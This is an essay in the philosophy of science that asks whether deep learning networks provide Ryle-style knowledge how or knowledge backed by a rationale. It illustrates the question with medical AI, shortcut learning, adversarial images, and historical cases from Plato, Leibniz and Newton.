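# Knowledge how and knowledge with a rationale: what deep learning models can provide

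## The question and how a deep network works

Deep learning is a way of programming computers by example. An automatic procedure adjusts a large network of simple calculating units until the network's answers fit a body of data, and the finished network then handles new cases. These networks classify images, translate, play Go and forecast illness, and they do some of these tasks as well as people or better. Philosophers of science disagree about what kind of knowledge, if any, this success gives us. The question matters in practice because a doctor or a judge may have to decide whether to act on an output that nobody can give reasons for.

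SleepFM, for example, estimates a person's risk of later disease from one night of recordings in a sleep laboratory (brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, muscle activity). Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained it on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people and found 130 conditions that it could forecast with fair accuracy. Bai (2026), in *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep*, reports a score of 0.89 for Parkinson's disease, which means that in 89% of pairs of patients, the one with the higher estimated risk is diagnosed first. It is much less clear what the network picks up in the recordings. "It doesn't explain that to us in English," James Zou, one of the senior researchers, told Bai.

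There are some clues to what lies behind these forecasts. Thapa and colleagues found that brain signals were more useful for forecasting mental and neurological illness, and heart signals for circulatory disease. Doctors also already suspected that disturbed sleep can be an early sign of Parkinson's. But a doctor can't learn from this what in a particular patient's recording raised the predicted risk, or why that feature is associated with the disease. The score for prostate cancer is also 0.89, but some of that success may have little to do with sleep, because the researchers supplied each patient's age and sex along with the recordings.

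SleepFM is not unusual. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) write in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* that networks that read electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) are the only kind of AI that has reduced deaths in a randomised trial. Yet there is still a basic limit on how far anyone can explain these networks' behaviour.

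In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher of science Donald Gillies (2024) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge how, a notion he adapts from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is the ability to do something well. People show that they have it by doing the thing, whether or not they can say how they do it. Knowledge with a rationale is knowledge of a result together with grounds that explain it and that people can follow, state and check. The grounds might be a theory, a cause, a proof, or a reasoned justification like the one a judge gives with a verdict. Gillies argues that deep networks provide knowledge how but, because people cannot follow them, mostly do not provide knowledge with a rationale.

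Gillies qualifies this in two ways. First, methods for explaining networks have had some success and may have more. Second, people who know what data a network was trained on know something about how it works, and can find some support for its results in that data. Gillies takes this second point from Emily Sullivan's discussion of Deep Patient, a network trained on hospital records. He adds that knowing the data helps less with large language models, whose training data are too vast and mixed for anyone to learn much from them. The thesis is therefore a generalisation with admitted exceptions, and how widely it holds depends on how large those exceptions turn out to be.

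### From one neuron to a trained network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function, called the activation function, to the sum. One common activation function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

For example, a neuron A might have two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −0.4. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and A passes on 0.6. If the second input rises to 3, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and A passes on 0. (Most neurons in real networks also add a constant, which training adjusts along with the weights.) Without the cutoff at zero, there would be no point in connecting neurons, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

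Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A "deep" network has many layers. Suppose A has a neighbour in the same layer, B, which receives the same two inputs with weights −1 and 1.5. For inputs 2 and 1, its sum is −0.5, so B passes on 0. A third neuron, C, forms the next layer and receives the outputs of A and B with weights 2 and 1. Its output, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 = 1.2, is the output of the whole network.

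Now suppose the right answer for these inputs was 2, so the network's output is 0.8 too low. Training calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by more where the weight has more effect. One such step (measuring error by its square, with a step size of 0.01) moves A's weights to 0.564 and −0.368 and C's weight on A to about 2.01. B's weights don't change, since B contributed nothing. With the same inputs, A now gives 0.76 and C gives about 1.53, so the shortfall has dropped from 0.8 to 0.47. The calculation set A's first weight to 0.564 without anyone choosing that value, and the next example will change it again.

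Real training repeats this step a huge number of times, using examples that shift the weights in different directions. The right answers don't have to come from human labels. According to Bai, in the first stage of SleepFM's training the researchers hid one type of signal and had the network reconstruct it from the others, and they added the patients' health records only afterwards.

When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and what remains is a single function from inputs to output. For the little network above, after its one step of training, one can write the function out in full:

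output = 2.01 × max(0, 0.564x₁ − 0.368x₂) + max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂)

Anyone can check it by hand. A large network is a function of the same sort, and in principle one could write it out too.

### Size and opacity

The network that started the current wave of deep learning did this on a much larger scale. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, and was trained on 1.2 million images. On test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, its best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses 17.0% of the time, far better than earlier systems. Training took five to six days, as Gillies recounts, and the network won the 2012 contest by more than ten percentage points.

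It is tiny by later standards. Amazon's language model Ergo has about 18,000 times as many parameters (the weights plus the added constants), according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Of these, 55 billion are active for any one token, a word or piece of a word. The parameters fill 2.22 terabytes in their most precise form, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Amazon has published all of them, and anyone with the disk space can download them, so the difficulty of understanding this network is not due to secrecy.

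Deep networks are hard to understand because they have so many neurons and a person can hold so little in mind at once, not because the mathematics is hard. Gillies points out that a student of high-school mathematics would recognise the functions inside a neuron. Reading out the weights at one per second would take six seconds for the three-neuron network, nearly two years without sleep for the 2012 network, and about 35,000 years for Ergo. Hearing all the weights of either large network would still explain little about how it works.

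This condition is usually called opacity. Later writers on machine learning have adopted the definition from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, but the definition applies easily to machine learning.

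On this definition, a network is opaque only relative to a particular person. The engineer who built a network for analysing heart traces knows its layout, its training data and the procedure that set its weights, while the cardiologist who uses it may know none of these. Opacity can also disappear over time. Humphreys considers simulations that compute numerical answers because nobody can solve the model's equations directly. He argues that if mathematicians found a formula for the solutions, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

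Under this definition, one missing element is enough to make a process opaque, though Humphreys notes that readers could define partial opacity for themselves. He also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when someone could never know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being they are. Gillies seems to need something close to essential opacity, since he describes most networks as unintelligible to human beings in general and thinks this is obvious for a network of 650,000 neurons.

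It may be less obvious than that. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence. This supports Gillies insofar as a complete record of small steps can leave people understanding nothing. But the water does have a temperature, which for most purposes is more useful than the tape. If trained networks have similar large-scale features, people might be able to follow them without ever reading the weights. The number of neurons doesn't settle whether they do, so the question needs investigation.

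The search is harder because the weights have no labels, whereas a symbol in a physicist's equation stands for a quantity such as mass or temperature. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, observe that machine learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, except in neuroscience, where an artificial neuron may stand for a real one. Even in the three-neuron network, where every number is visible, 0.564 does not measure anything.

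### What needs explaining, and who knows

When people complain that nobody can explain a network's result, they may mean that nobody knows how the network arrived at it, or that nobody knows why it should be true. In the first case they lack an explanation of the network, and in the second they lack a rationale, meaning grounds for believing the output. Buijsman and Durán report a similar contrast from work by Srećković and colleagues, between explaining the process that led to a prediction and explaining the phenomenon that the prediction is about.

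An explanation and a rationale can exist without each other. Six weights and a few sums completely explain the three-neuron network, but it has no rationale, because nothing in the arithmetic gives a reason to think that 1.53 is correct about anything. Conversely, if a network produces a mathematical proof, mathematicians can get a rationale for the theorem by checking the proof line by line, without looking at the network's weights.

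In medicine the two are easier to mix up. *Signal or noise?* (2026), on methods for explaining networks that read heart traces, proposes a scale of explainability from zero to five. At level zero the doctor gets only an output, such as "Atrial fibrillation: 97%". At level one the system highlights the part of the trace that was important to the prediction, so the doctor learns something about the network but nothing yet about the heart. The system gives a reason why the feature supports the diagnosis only at level four, for instance that a certain pattern of raised and lowered segments suggests a heart attack. This reason is the beginning of a rationale, but it might not be what produced the output.

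The same distinction applies to the SleepFM findings. The finding that heart signals count for more in forecasts of heart disease is a fact about the network. Emmanuel Mignot, the other senior researcher, also told Bai that health problems seemed to occur when parts of the body were out of sync, such as when the brain looks asleep but the heart looks awake. This is closer to a rationale because it is a testable claim about patients, though it doesn't yet include a mechanism.

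Gillies starts from the philosopher Jun Otsuka, who asks what knowledge we can attribute to the models themselves. Otsuka borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which is a more or less direct response to one's surroundings, and reflective knowledge, which includes an understanding of how a belief came about and where it fits in a wider whole. He thinks it is hard to deny that deep learning models have some form of animal knowledge, but finds it unclear whether they have reflective knowledge or ever will. We can still ask what the models do for people without settling that question. Gillies mostly writes of the knowledge that networks "provide" or "produce", which suggests that somebody receives it.

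It is a little odd, though, to speak of people receiving knowledge how from a network. Someone who uses a translation network to read an Italian letter gets a translation but still does not know Italian. If anything has the skill, it is the network, and the person only gets to use it. A rationale, by contrast, consists of grounds that people can state and check, so they don't have one until they can do both, whatever may be going on inside the network.

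For anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's output, the main question is what people get from it. Humphreys calls the present arrangement, in which machines carry out part of science and people have to deal with the results, the "hybrid scenario". He thinks we could set human cognitive abilities aside if science were completely automated. A doctor reading a SleepFM forecast can't do that, because she has to decide what to tell the patient.

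## Checking that a network knows how to do something

When a network seems to have a skill that its users lack, they need a way to check whether it does, and they usually can't do this by asking for its reasons. People have a similar problem with each other, because they can't explain much of what they do well. Gilbert Ryle built his account of knowledge how on such cases.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which *Deep Learning and Knowledge* quotes at length, Ryle describes a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot say what rules he follows. He also describes a boy learning chess. At first the boy recites the rules and asks how they apply to the current position. Before long he follows them without thinking of them. He may even become unable to recite them, which doesn't matter as long as he still follows them when he plays.

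The rules of chess existed before the boy started playing, but in many skills the practice comes before the rules. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, points out that people fished, cooked and reasoned well before Izaak Walton, Mrs Beeton and Aristotle wrote down the principles. He thinks written principles are useful mainly for teaching beginners.

Ryle argued against the view, which he called intellectualist, that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule and then applies it. His main objection is that this leads to a regress. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. A chess player, for example, may think of a maxim that is irrelevant to the position. So if every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, the earlier act needs one too, and nobody could ever begin.

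Supplying more rules doesn't help. Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he can't see which tip fits the position or how to use it. In another example, from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows from them. The teacher adds a further premise, that if these premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but he still can't draw the inference, and no additional premise will give him that ability.

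AI researchers ran into a practical version of this difficulty in the 1970s. They were building expert systems, programs that worked from explicit rules, and they hoped to get the rules by questioning experts. As Gillies recounts, the experts very often couldn't say what rules they used, if they used any. Training a network on examples avoids the problem because nobody has to state the rules. But anyone who wants to know the rules afterwards faces much the same difficulty as those researchers did.

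### Whether a skill is knowledge of a fact

The intellectualist view has come back since Ryle. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of it in 2001, which Brogaard (2012) summarises in *Knowledge-How*. On their account, a person knows how to do something if and only if there is some relevant way of doing it, and the person knows that this is a way for them to do it. Knowing how to ride a bicycle then means knowing a fact about a way of riding.

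Part of the case for this is linguistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. If Mary knows where her piano is, she knows a fact that answers the question "Where is it?" The sentence "Mary knows how to play the piano" seems to have the same structure, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "How could I play it?" Critics reply that some languages work differently. Russian has a separate verb for having a skill, which is never followed by a question or a that-clause.

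Intellectualists also have an answer to the regress. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without a thought, and in doing so uses her knowledge that this is how the door opens. If people can use a fact without first considering it, the regress doesn't start. (This example is from the philosopher Carl Ginet.)

It's harder to explain why people who know all the facts may still lack the skill. Brogaard imagines Tim, a philosophy professor who studies two books on skiing. He knows that beginners slow down by bringing the tips of their skis together and where to lean in a turn, but he can't ski. Stanley and Williamson would reply that Tim has the right knowledge but not "under a practical guise", meaning roughly that he doesn't have it in a form he can act on. Several critics find this obscure, and some suspect that "practical guise" is just another name for the ability. Carlotta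 Pavese tries to make the idea clearer by comparing a practical guise to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out.

Some cases are awkward for Ryle's side too. The figure skater Irina Slutskaya knew exactly what a jump with five turns would require, but she couldn't do one. It seems natural to say that she knew how, although she would fail any test of performance. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington go to the opposite extreme from Stanley and Williamson. They argue that knowing a fact consists in knowing how to represent it and how to use the representation to guide action.

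Gillies's contrast doesn't depend on who wins this argument, because he contrasts knowledge how with only one kind of factual knowledge, knowledge with a rationale. He expects people with a skill to know some facts as well. Francesca, an imaginary ten-year-old who plays chess, surely knows that bishops move diagonally. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Ryle's wit knows that a particular way of telling a story is a way to make people laugh. He still has no rationale, because he can't say why they laugh.

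If the intellectualist view is right, having a skill means knowing a fact, so a network can have a skill only if it can know facts. A good score doesn't obviously show that it can.

### What a score establishes

With people, the check is usually simple. To find out whether Francesca can speak Italian, play the piano and play chess, Gillies would talk to her in Italian, ask her to play a piece and challenge her to a game. But skilled people sometimes fail. The gymnast Simone Biles couldn't do her usual vaults at the 2020 Olympics because she had lost her sense of where she was in the air. Gillies would reject a claim to knowledge how while the person can't perform, and accept it again once they can. This standard is stricter than ordinary speech and rules out Slutskaya's jump, but it gives testers something definite to look for.

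The equivalent for a network is a set of cases that played no part in its training and to which the testers know the right answers. Suppose it gets 9,700 out of 10,000 right. Its measured accuracy is 97%, and the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0033

or about 0.33 percentage points either way. (The factor 1.96 is the conventional choice. It gives a range that would include the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 such tests.) So the true figure probably lies between 96.7% and 97.3%. If the testers had used only 100 cases and the network had got 97 right, the margin would have been about ten times as wide.

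This calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population in which people will use the network. Ten thousand X-rays from 500 patients provide less evidence than 10,000 X-rays from different patients, because images of the same person resemble each other. The margin also doesn't apply to any other population. Suppose that 9,500 of the cases were of a common type and the network got 98% of them right (9,310), while the other 500 were of a rare type and it got 78% right (390), for a total of 9,700. In a clinic where half the patients have the rare type, the same network would be right only 88% of the time.

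Testers also need something to compare the score with. If 97% of the patients in the test are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" every time also scores 97%, and nobody would say it knows how to diagnose anything. This is one reason medical researchers often prefer a ranking score like SleepFM's. A program that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5 on that measure, the same as tossing a coin.

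### Shortcuts and altered images

A network can do well for the wrong reason, even on a careful test. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. Their best network scored 0.931 at ranking patients with pneumonia above patients without it on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third institution, Indiana University.

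About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the images from the other source, and networks could identify which hospital system an image came from almost perfectly. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would have scored about 0.86. The networks' apparent skill at recognising pneumonia may therefore have come partly from recognising the hospital.

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but has no real connection to the task. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues uncovered in 2019. An image classifier was recognising horses by a watermark, because all the photographs of horses in its training set carried one. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the classifier passed.

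Shortcuts are an unsurprising result of training. If a watermark always appears with the label "horse", a network can reduce its error as much by detecting the watermark as by recognizing the animal. The watermark may even be easier to learn, since it looks the same every time.

A larger test from the same collection would only have given a more precise estimate of how well the classifier does on watermarked photographs. Leibniz made a similar complaint about relying on past instances. To catch a shortcut, testers need images that contain only the shortcut or only the real feature, such as a car with the watermark or a horse without it. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs. It might go by the ears (pointed for cats, floppy for dogs) or by the pupils (slits for cats, circles for dogs). The two rules give the same answers on ordinary photographs, but different answers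 for a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils.

Testers can only separate features they have thought of. Testing at a new hospital partly avoids this problem, because many things change at once and nobody has to guess in advance which of them matter. A hospital considering a network would therefore learn more from testing it on a few hundred of its own recent patients than from a very precise score obtained elsewhere.

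Altered images cause a different sort of failure. Gillies mentions a network that reclassified a photograph of an elephant as a car after changes too small for the eye to notice, and a self-driving car's network that failed to detect a stop sign with a few Post-it notes on it. An image like the altered elephant is unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker can find one by adapting the training method to keep the weights fixed and calculate how each pixel should change to increase the error.

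Small changes can have a large effect because a neuron adds up its inputs. Take a neuron with 10,000 inputs whose weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. If an attacker changes every input by 0.01, each in the direction that does the most damage, the neuron's sum shifts by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nobody would notice a change of 0.01 in a pixel.

Images like these almost never turn up in an ordinary sample, so they hardly affect a score of 97%. But they suggest that the score supports fewer conclusions about a network than it would about a person. After hearing Francesca speak fluent Italian for ten minutes, people can be fairly confident that she will also manage a conversation tomorrow, on another subject and in a noisier room, because they have known many Italian speakers and know roughly what mistakes to expect. They have much less experience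 with the mistakes networks make, but it suggests that these can be very strange.

### The skills on Gillies's list

Gillies supports the claim that networks provide knowledge how with eight achievements from a textbook by the AI researcher François Chollet. Three are near-human recognition of images, speech and handwriting. The others are improved translation, improved text-to-speech conversion, near-human driving, answering questions in ordinary language, and playing Go better than any person. He chose these because people have the same skills, which makes the comparison direct. Since the human skills are clearly knowledge how, he infers that networks can produce it too.

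The inference seems broadly right, but "near-human-level" describes a score, and two performers with the same score may rely on quite different things. The horse classifier would have compared well with a person on its own test set.

The list is dated, but mostly in ways that strengthen Gillies's case. Chollet compiled it several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and systems now write essays and computer programs on request, which goes beyond the list's "answering questions". Driving is a more complicated case, because Gillies includes it in the list but then argues that self-driving cars are unlikely to become a reality. His reason is that they can crash in ways that nobody can explain and that cause major disruption.

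This was doubtful even when he wrote it, in late 2024. Alphabet's Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu was doing the same in Wuhan. Waymo has since added other American cities. So driverless cars are a reality, at least in the areas where these companies operate.

Gillies may still be right about strange errors. A Waymo car has laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, and a detailed map of the streets. If Post-it notes on a stop sign make the sign-reading part fail, the map may still show a stop sign at that corner. So it is the whole system that knows how to drive, and the evidence for its skill comes from particular cities. A network that had to drive by camera alone on unfamiliar roads would need a separate test.

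Gillies is less worried about translation, because he expects a person to look over the result and easily notice a bizarre mistake. That is true of a publisher with a bilingual editor. But readers who don't know the original language can only notice mistakes that make the translation sound odd, so they will miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

### Knowledge how, or only reliable behaviour

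Ryle might not have accepted a good score as enough to show that a network knows how to do something. He distinguishes drill, which produces habits, from training, which produces skills. A circus seal learns its tricks by drill, and a recruit learns to march the same way. Both can then perform perfectly without using any intelligence. When the recruit is trained in shooting and map-reading, he learns to judge his own performance, including what counts as a mistake and how to avoid or correct it.

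An image classifier looks more like the seal in this respect. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it will keep misreading the same X-ray in the same way until engineers retrain it, however many doctors point out the mistake. The training procedure did measure and correct its errors, but that procedure is no longer running. Unlike the seal, which repeats a few set tricks, the classifier also handles images it has not processed before, so Ryle's two categories don't fit it very well.

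Language models come closer to the recruit. They can often revise an answer when a user objects, or fix a program after an attempt to run it fails. But the weights stay the same here too, so the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the text the model is working from, or in notes the system keeps.

It's also unclear how demanding Ryle meant to be. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, agrees that someone with a trained skill watches for errors to correct and may be able to justify what they do. But she also says that a puppy that has learned to sit on command knows how to behave, in Ryle's technical sense. If that's enough for knowing how, it's hard to see why a network that plays Go better than any person wouldn't know how to play Go.

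Some philosophers would say that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Katherine Hawley, in which Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps her cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie succeeds every time she tries, but it seems wrong to say she knows how to annoy him. A natural explanation is that she can't do it intentionally. This condition would be hard to apply to networks, because there is no agreement on whether they intend anything. But the example also resembles the pneumonia case. The X-ray network succeeded, at least in part, by a different method from the one its users would have supposed, and it did worse when that method was unavailable.

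It would help to know what inside a network produces the right answers. Budding proposes a way to find out, based on the philosopher Martin Davies's distinction between three ways a system can be said to know a rule. A system with explicit knowledge stores the rule and looks it up, as the expert systems did. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule describes, whatever the cause. Tacit knowledge lies between these. The system contains no statement of the rule, but a single internal structure produces all the behaviour that the rule covers.

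Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and several similar sentences with "Paris". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use one mechanism for all of them. Its answers don't show which. But if it uses one mechanism, changing that mechanism should change all the answers about the tower and leave answers about other places the same. If it memorised the sentences separately, a change will affect only one of them.

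Meng and colleagues did an experiment of this kind in 2022. They first disrupted the signals inside a language model until it could no longer give the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Next they edited the weights there so that the model gave another city as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The change mostly carried over to other wordings of the same fact and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model generated text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

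Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge, but she acknowledges its limits. Some edits failed to carry over, and some affected unrelated facts. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work, they found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. The experiment used an early model, GPT-J. Davies thought that networks couldn't meet his conditions, because inputs with the same meaning don't share an identical pattern inside the network. Budding has to relax this condition so that similar patterns are enough. She also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word for what the experiment found.

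The experiment concerned facts, such as where a tower stands, and it's not obvious what the equivalent test would be for skills such as driving or diagnosis. Even if investigators found a single mechanism behind a network's successes, that wouldn't be enough to show that it has a skill. The horse classifier may well have had one mechanism behind all its correct answers about horses, but that mechanism detected a watermark. Investigators would also have to work out what the mechanism responds to and whether it would work in other settings.

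So networks have knowledge how in Gillies's sense for the kinds of cases people have tested them on. Ryle's stricter notion fits them only in part, and the experiments on tacit knowledge don't settle the question. For a hospital choosing a network, the stricter notion is mainly useful for suggesting further tests. Staff can check how the network responds to correction and whether it still succeeds when the obvious cues are missing.

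Ryle believed that it is always possible in principle, though perhaps not in practice, to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He seems to have had in mind principles like those Mrs Beeton extracted from good cooking. Someone might one day extract similar principles from a network, but they might not explain why it succeeds. A recipe, for example, can include an instruction to rest the dough for an hour without explaining why resting it helps.

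## What a rationale must do

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates denies that public speaking is a skilled art. Sharples's *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* (1994) explains that Socrates groups it with sophistry, cosmetics and cookery, which people learn from experience and practise without being able to give an account of what they do. Socrates expects a doctor to know what a treatment does to the body. He adds that a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook to persuade an audience of children that he knew which foods were healthy.

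Sharples remarks that cooks might well be indignant at this, and it seems odd to deny that they have a skill. But the cook wins the contest because he knows what children like, so his win isn't evidence that the food is good for them.

Plato accepted that people can get good results without an account. In *Meno*, Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larisa. One knows the road, while the other has never travelled it but happens to have the right opinion about which road it is. Either can lead travellers there. Meno suggests that the guide with knowledge will always be right and the other only sometimes. Socrates objects that someone whose opinion is always right will always guide people correctly, so reliability isn't what makes knowledge better.

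Socrates answers that knowledge lasts. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend would run away unless someone tied them down. Reasoning about the cause ties down an opinion. The translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation* calls this "an account of the reason why". If a stranger swears that the road leads somewhere else, a guide with only an opinion can't answer him. The example doesn't quite fit, since having walked a road isn't the same as knowing a cause. Socrates also admits that he is partly guessing, and claims to know only that true opinion and knowledge are different.

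In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle illustrates the distinction with a medical example. A person with experience remembers that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain illness. A person with the art judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness. Both know that the remedy works, but the person with the art also knows why, and Aristotle thinks the ability to teach is a good sign of this knowledge. In *Physics*, he adds that people don't think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it.

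Aristotle considers experience no worse than theory as a guide to action. Doctors treat individuals such as Callias or Socrates, not mankind in general, so someone who has the theory without the experience will often fail to cure. This counts in favour of a network that forecasts well, regardless of what its users can explain.

Aristotle's example also shows, though he didn't intend it to, that an account of the reason why has to be at least roughly correct. The constitutions he mentions, the phlegmatic and the bilious, belong to a theory of bodily fluids that medicine gave up long ago. A doctor of his time could state that theory, teach it and apply it to new patients, even though it was wrong.

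### The rule that failed in the Arctic

In Leibniz's day, an "empiric" was a doctor who had a practice but no theory. In *Monadology*, written in 1714, Leibniz says people act like empirics when they go by memory alone, which he thinks they do in three-quarters of their actions. A dog that runs away at the sight of a stick is also going by memory alone. Most people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, and only the astronomer judges this by reason.

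The astronomer's advantage shows when a rule fails. Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, observes that the Greeks, the Romans and every other people then known had always seen day turn into night and night into day within twenty-four hours. Anyone who concluded that this happens everywhere would have been wrong, because it doesn't in the far north. (The translation Gillies quotes names Nova Zembla, a group of Arctic islands north of Russia.) The countless instances supporting the rule all came from places where it holds, much as the horse photographs in the earlier example all carried the watermark.

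Astronomy makes it possible to calculate where the rule holds:

cos H = −tan φ × tan δ

Here φ is the latitude of the place, δ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day (never more than 23.4 degrees from the equator), and H is the angle through which the Earth turns between noon and sunset, at 15 degrees an hour. In Rome, at latitude 41.9, the right-hand side at midsummer is −0.39, so H is about 113 degrees and the sun sets about seven and a half hours after noon. On Nova Zembla, at latitude 75, the right-hand side is −1.6. No angle has a cosine below −1, so the sun does not set. By the same formula, the sun stays up there from about the beginning of May until the middle of August.

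Leibniz says that wise people look into the reason behind a regularity to know when to allow for exceptions. The formula specifies the exceptions precisely by replacing "everywhere" with a condition on latitude and date, and anyone can use it for a place that nobody has visited.

Greek astronomers such as Geminus worked out from the geometry of the sphere that a day at the pole must last six months, though none of them had been anywhere near it. They also believed that the sun went round a stationary Earth. Day lengths are the same whether the sun or the Earth moves, so a theory can show correctly where a rule fails and still be wrong about the underlying mechanism.

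### Direct and indirect confirmation

Karl Popper used almost the same example more than two centuries later. Gillies reports that Popper thought the statement "the sun rises in Rome once in every twenty-four hours" isn't very testable by itself. It becomes much better supported once people can derive it from Newton's theory and the rotation of the Earth, which scientists can test in many other ways.

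Gillies uses this to distinguish direct from indirect confirmation. Observations of sunrise and sunset directly confirm the day-and-night rule. Observations of tides, pendulums, planets and projectiles confirm Newton's theory. Since the corrected rule follows from that theory (with the Earth's rotation included), these observations also confirm the rule indirectly, though before Newton nobody would have thought pendulums were relevant to it.

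The Moon shows how this works in numbers. Near the Earth's surface, a falling stone accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared. Newton held that the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from its centre. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre as the stone is, so the acceleration there should be

9.81 / 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

The orbit provides a second way of getting this figure. A body that goes round a circle of radius r once every T seconds accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Sixty Earth radii are about 382 million metres, and the Moon takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes to go round, or about 2.36 million seconds. This gives

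4π² × (3.82 × 10⁸) / (2.36 × 10⁶)² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

The unrounded figures agree to within one per cent. The first figure comes from things falling on Earth and the second from observing the sky, and without the theory we would have no reason to expect them to match. An accurate table of the Moon's past positions, or a network trained on orbits, might predict where the Moon will be next month without giving its users any reason to expect stones to fall in any particular way.

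Newton did the calculation with distances. In *The Mathematical Principles*, he imagines the Moon stopping in its orbit and dropping towards the Earth. It would fall a little over 15 Paris feet in the first minute (a Paris foot is about 32 centimetres). At the Earth's surface the force would be 60 × 60 times as strong, but in one second a body falls only 1/(60 × 60) as far as it does in a minute. The two factors cancel, so a stone should fall a little over 15 Paris feet in its first second. Huygens had already worked out the same distance from pendulum measurements. Newton then argues that only one force is involved. If gravity were different from the force that holds the Moon in its orbit, both would act on the stone, and it would fall about 30 Paris feet in the first second.

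This check could have failed, and at first it did. According to the nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell, Newton's early calculation had the Moon falling 13 feet a minute, when the theory required more than 15. The usual explanation is that he used too small a figure for the size of the Earth. *Newton's two 'Moon-tests'* traces the better figure he used later to the French astronomer Jean Picard, whose measurements appeared in 1684.

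Newton's theory also corrected Galileo's rule for falling bodies, which treated gravity as uniform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* describes uniform gravity as a limiting case of Newton's law. Ten kilometres up, gravity is only about 0.3% weaker than on the ground, so Galileo's rule works well near the ground. At the distance of the Moon, it is wrong by a factor of 3,600. Einstein later showed that Newton's theory is itself a limiting case of his own.

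But the argument for indirect confirmation seems to assume that whatever confirms a theory also confirms everything that follows from it, which isn't true in general. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and says that it is black. The chance that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If it is the ace of spades, it must be an ace, yet the chance that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13.

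The argument does work when the evidence makes the theory very probable, because whatever follows from a theory is at least as probable as the theory. A theory with only a little evidence behind it may lend no support to its consequences. Newton's theory is false if taken as exact, but the evidence makes it very probable that the theory is accurate for slow bodies and weak gravity, which is enough to support the day-and-night rule.

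### Correlation and cause

Newton's conclusion about the Moon is a claim about a cause, as *From the Phenomena of Motions to the Forces of Nature* (1990) points out. Most sciences have no law as general as Newton's, and their rationales are more often causal claims that rest on several kinds of evidence. Gillies regards this as a special case of explanation by laws, where the law has the form "A causes B".

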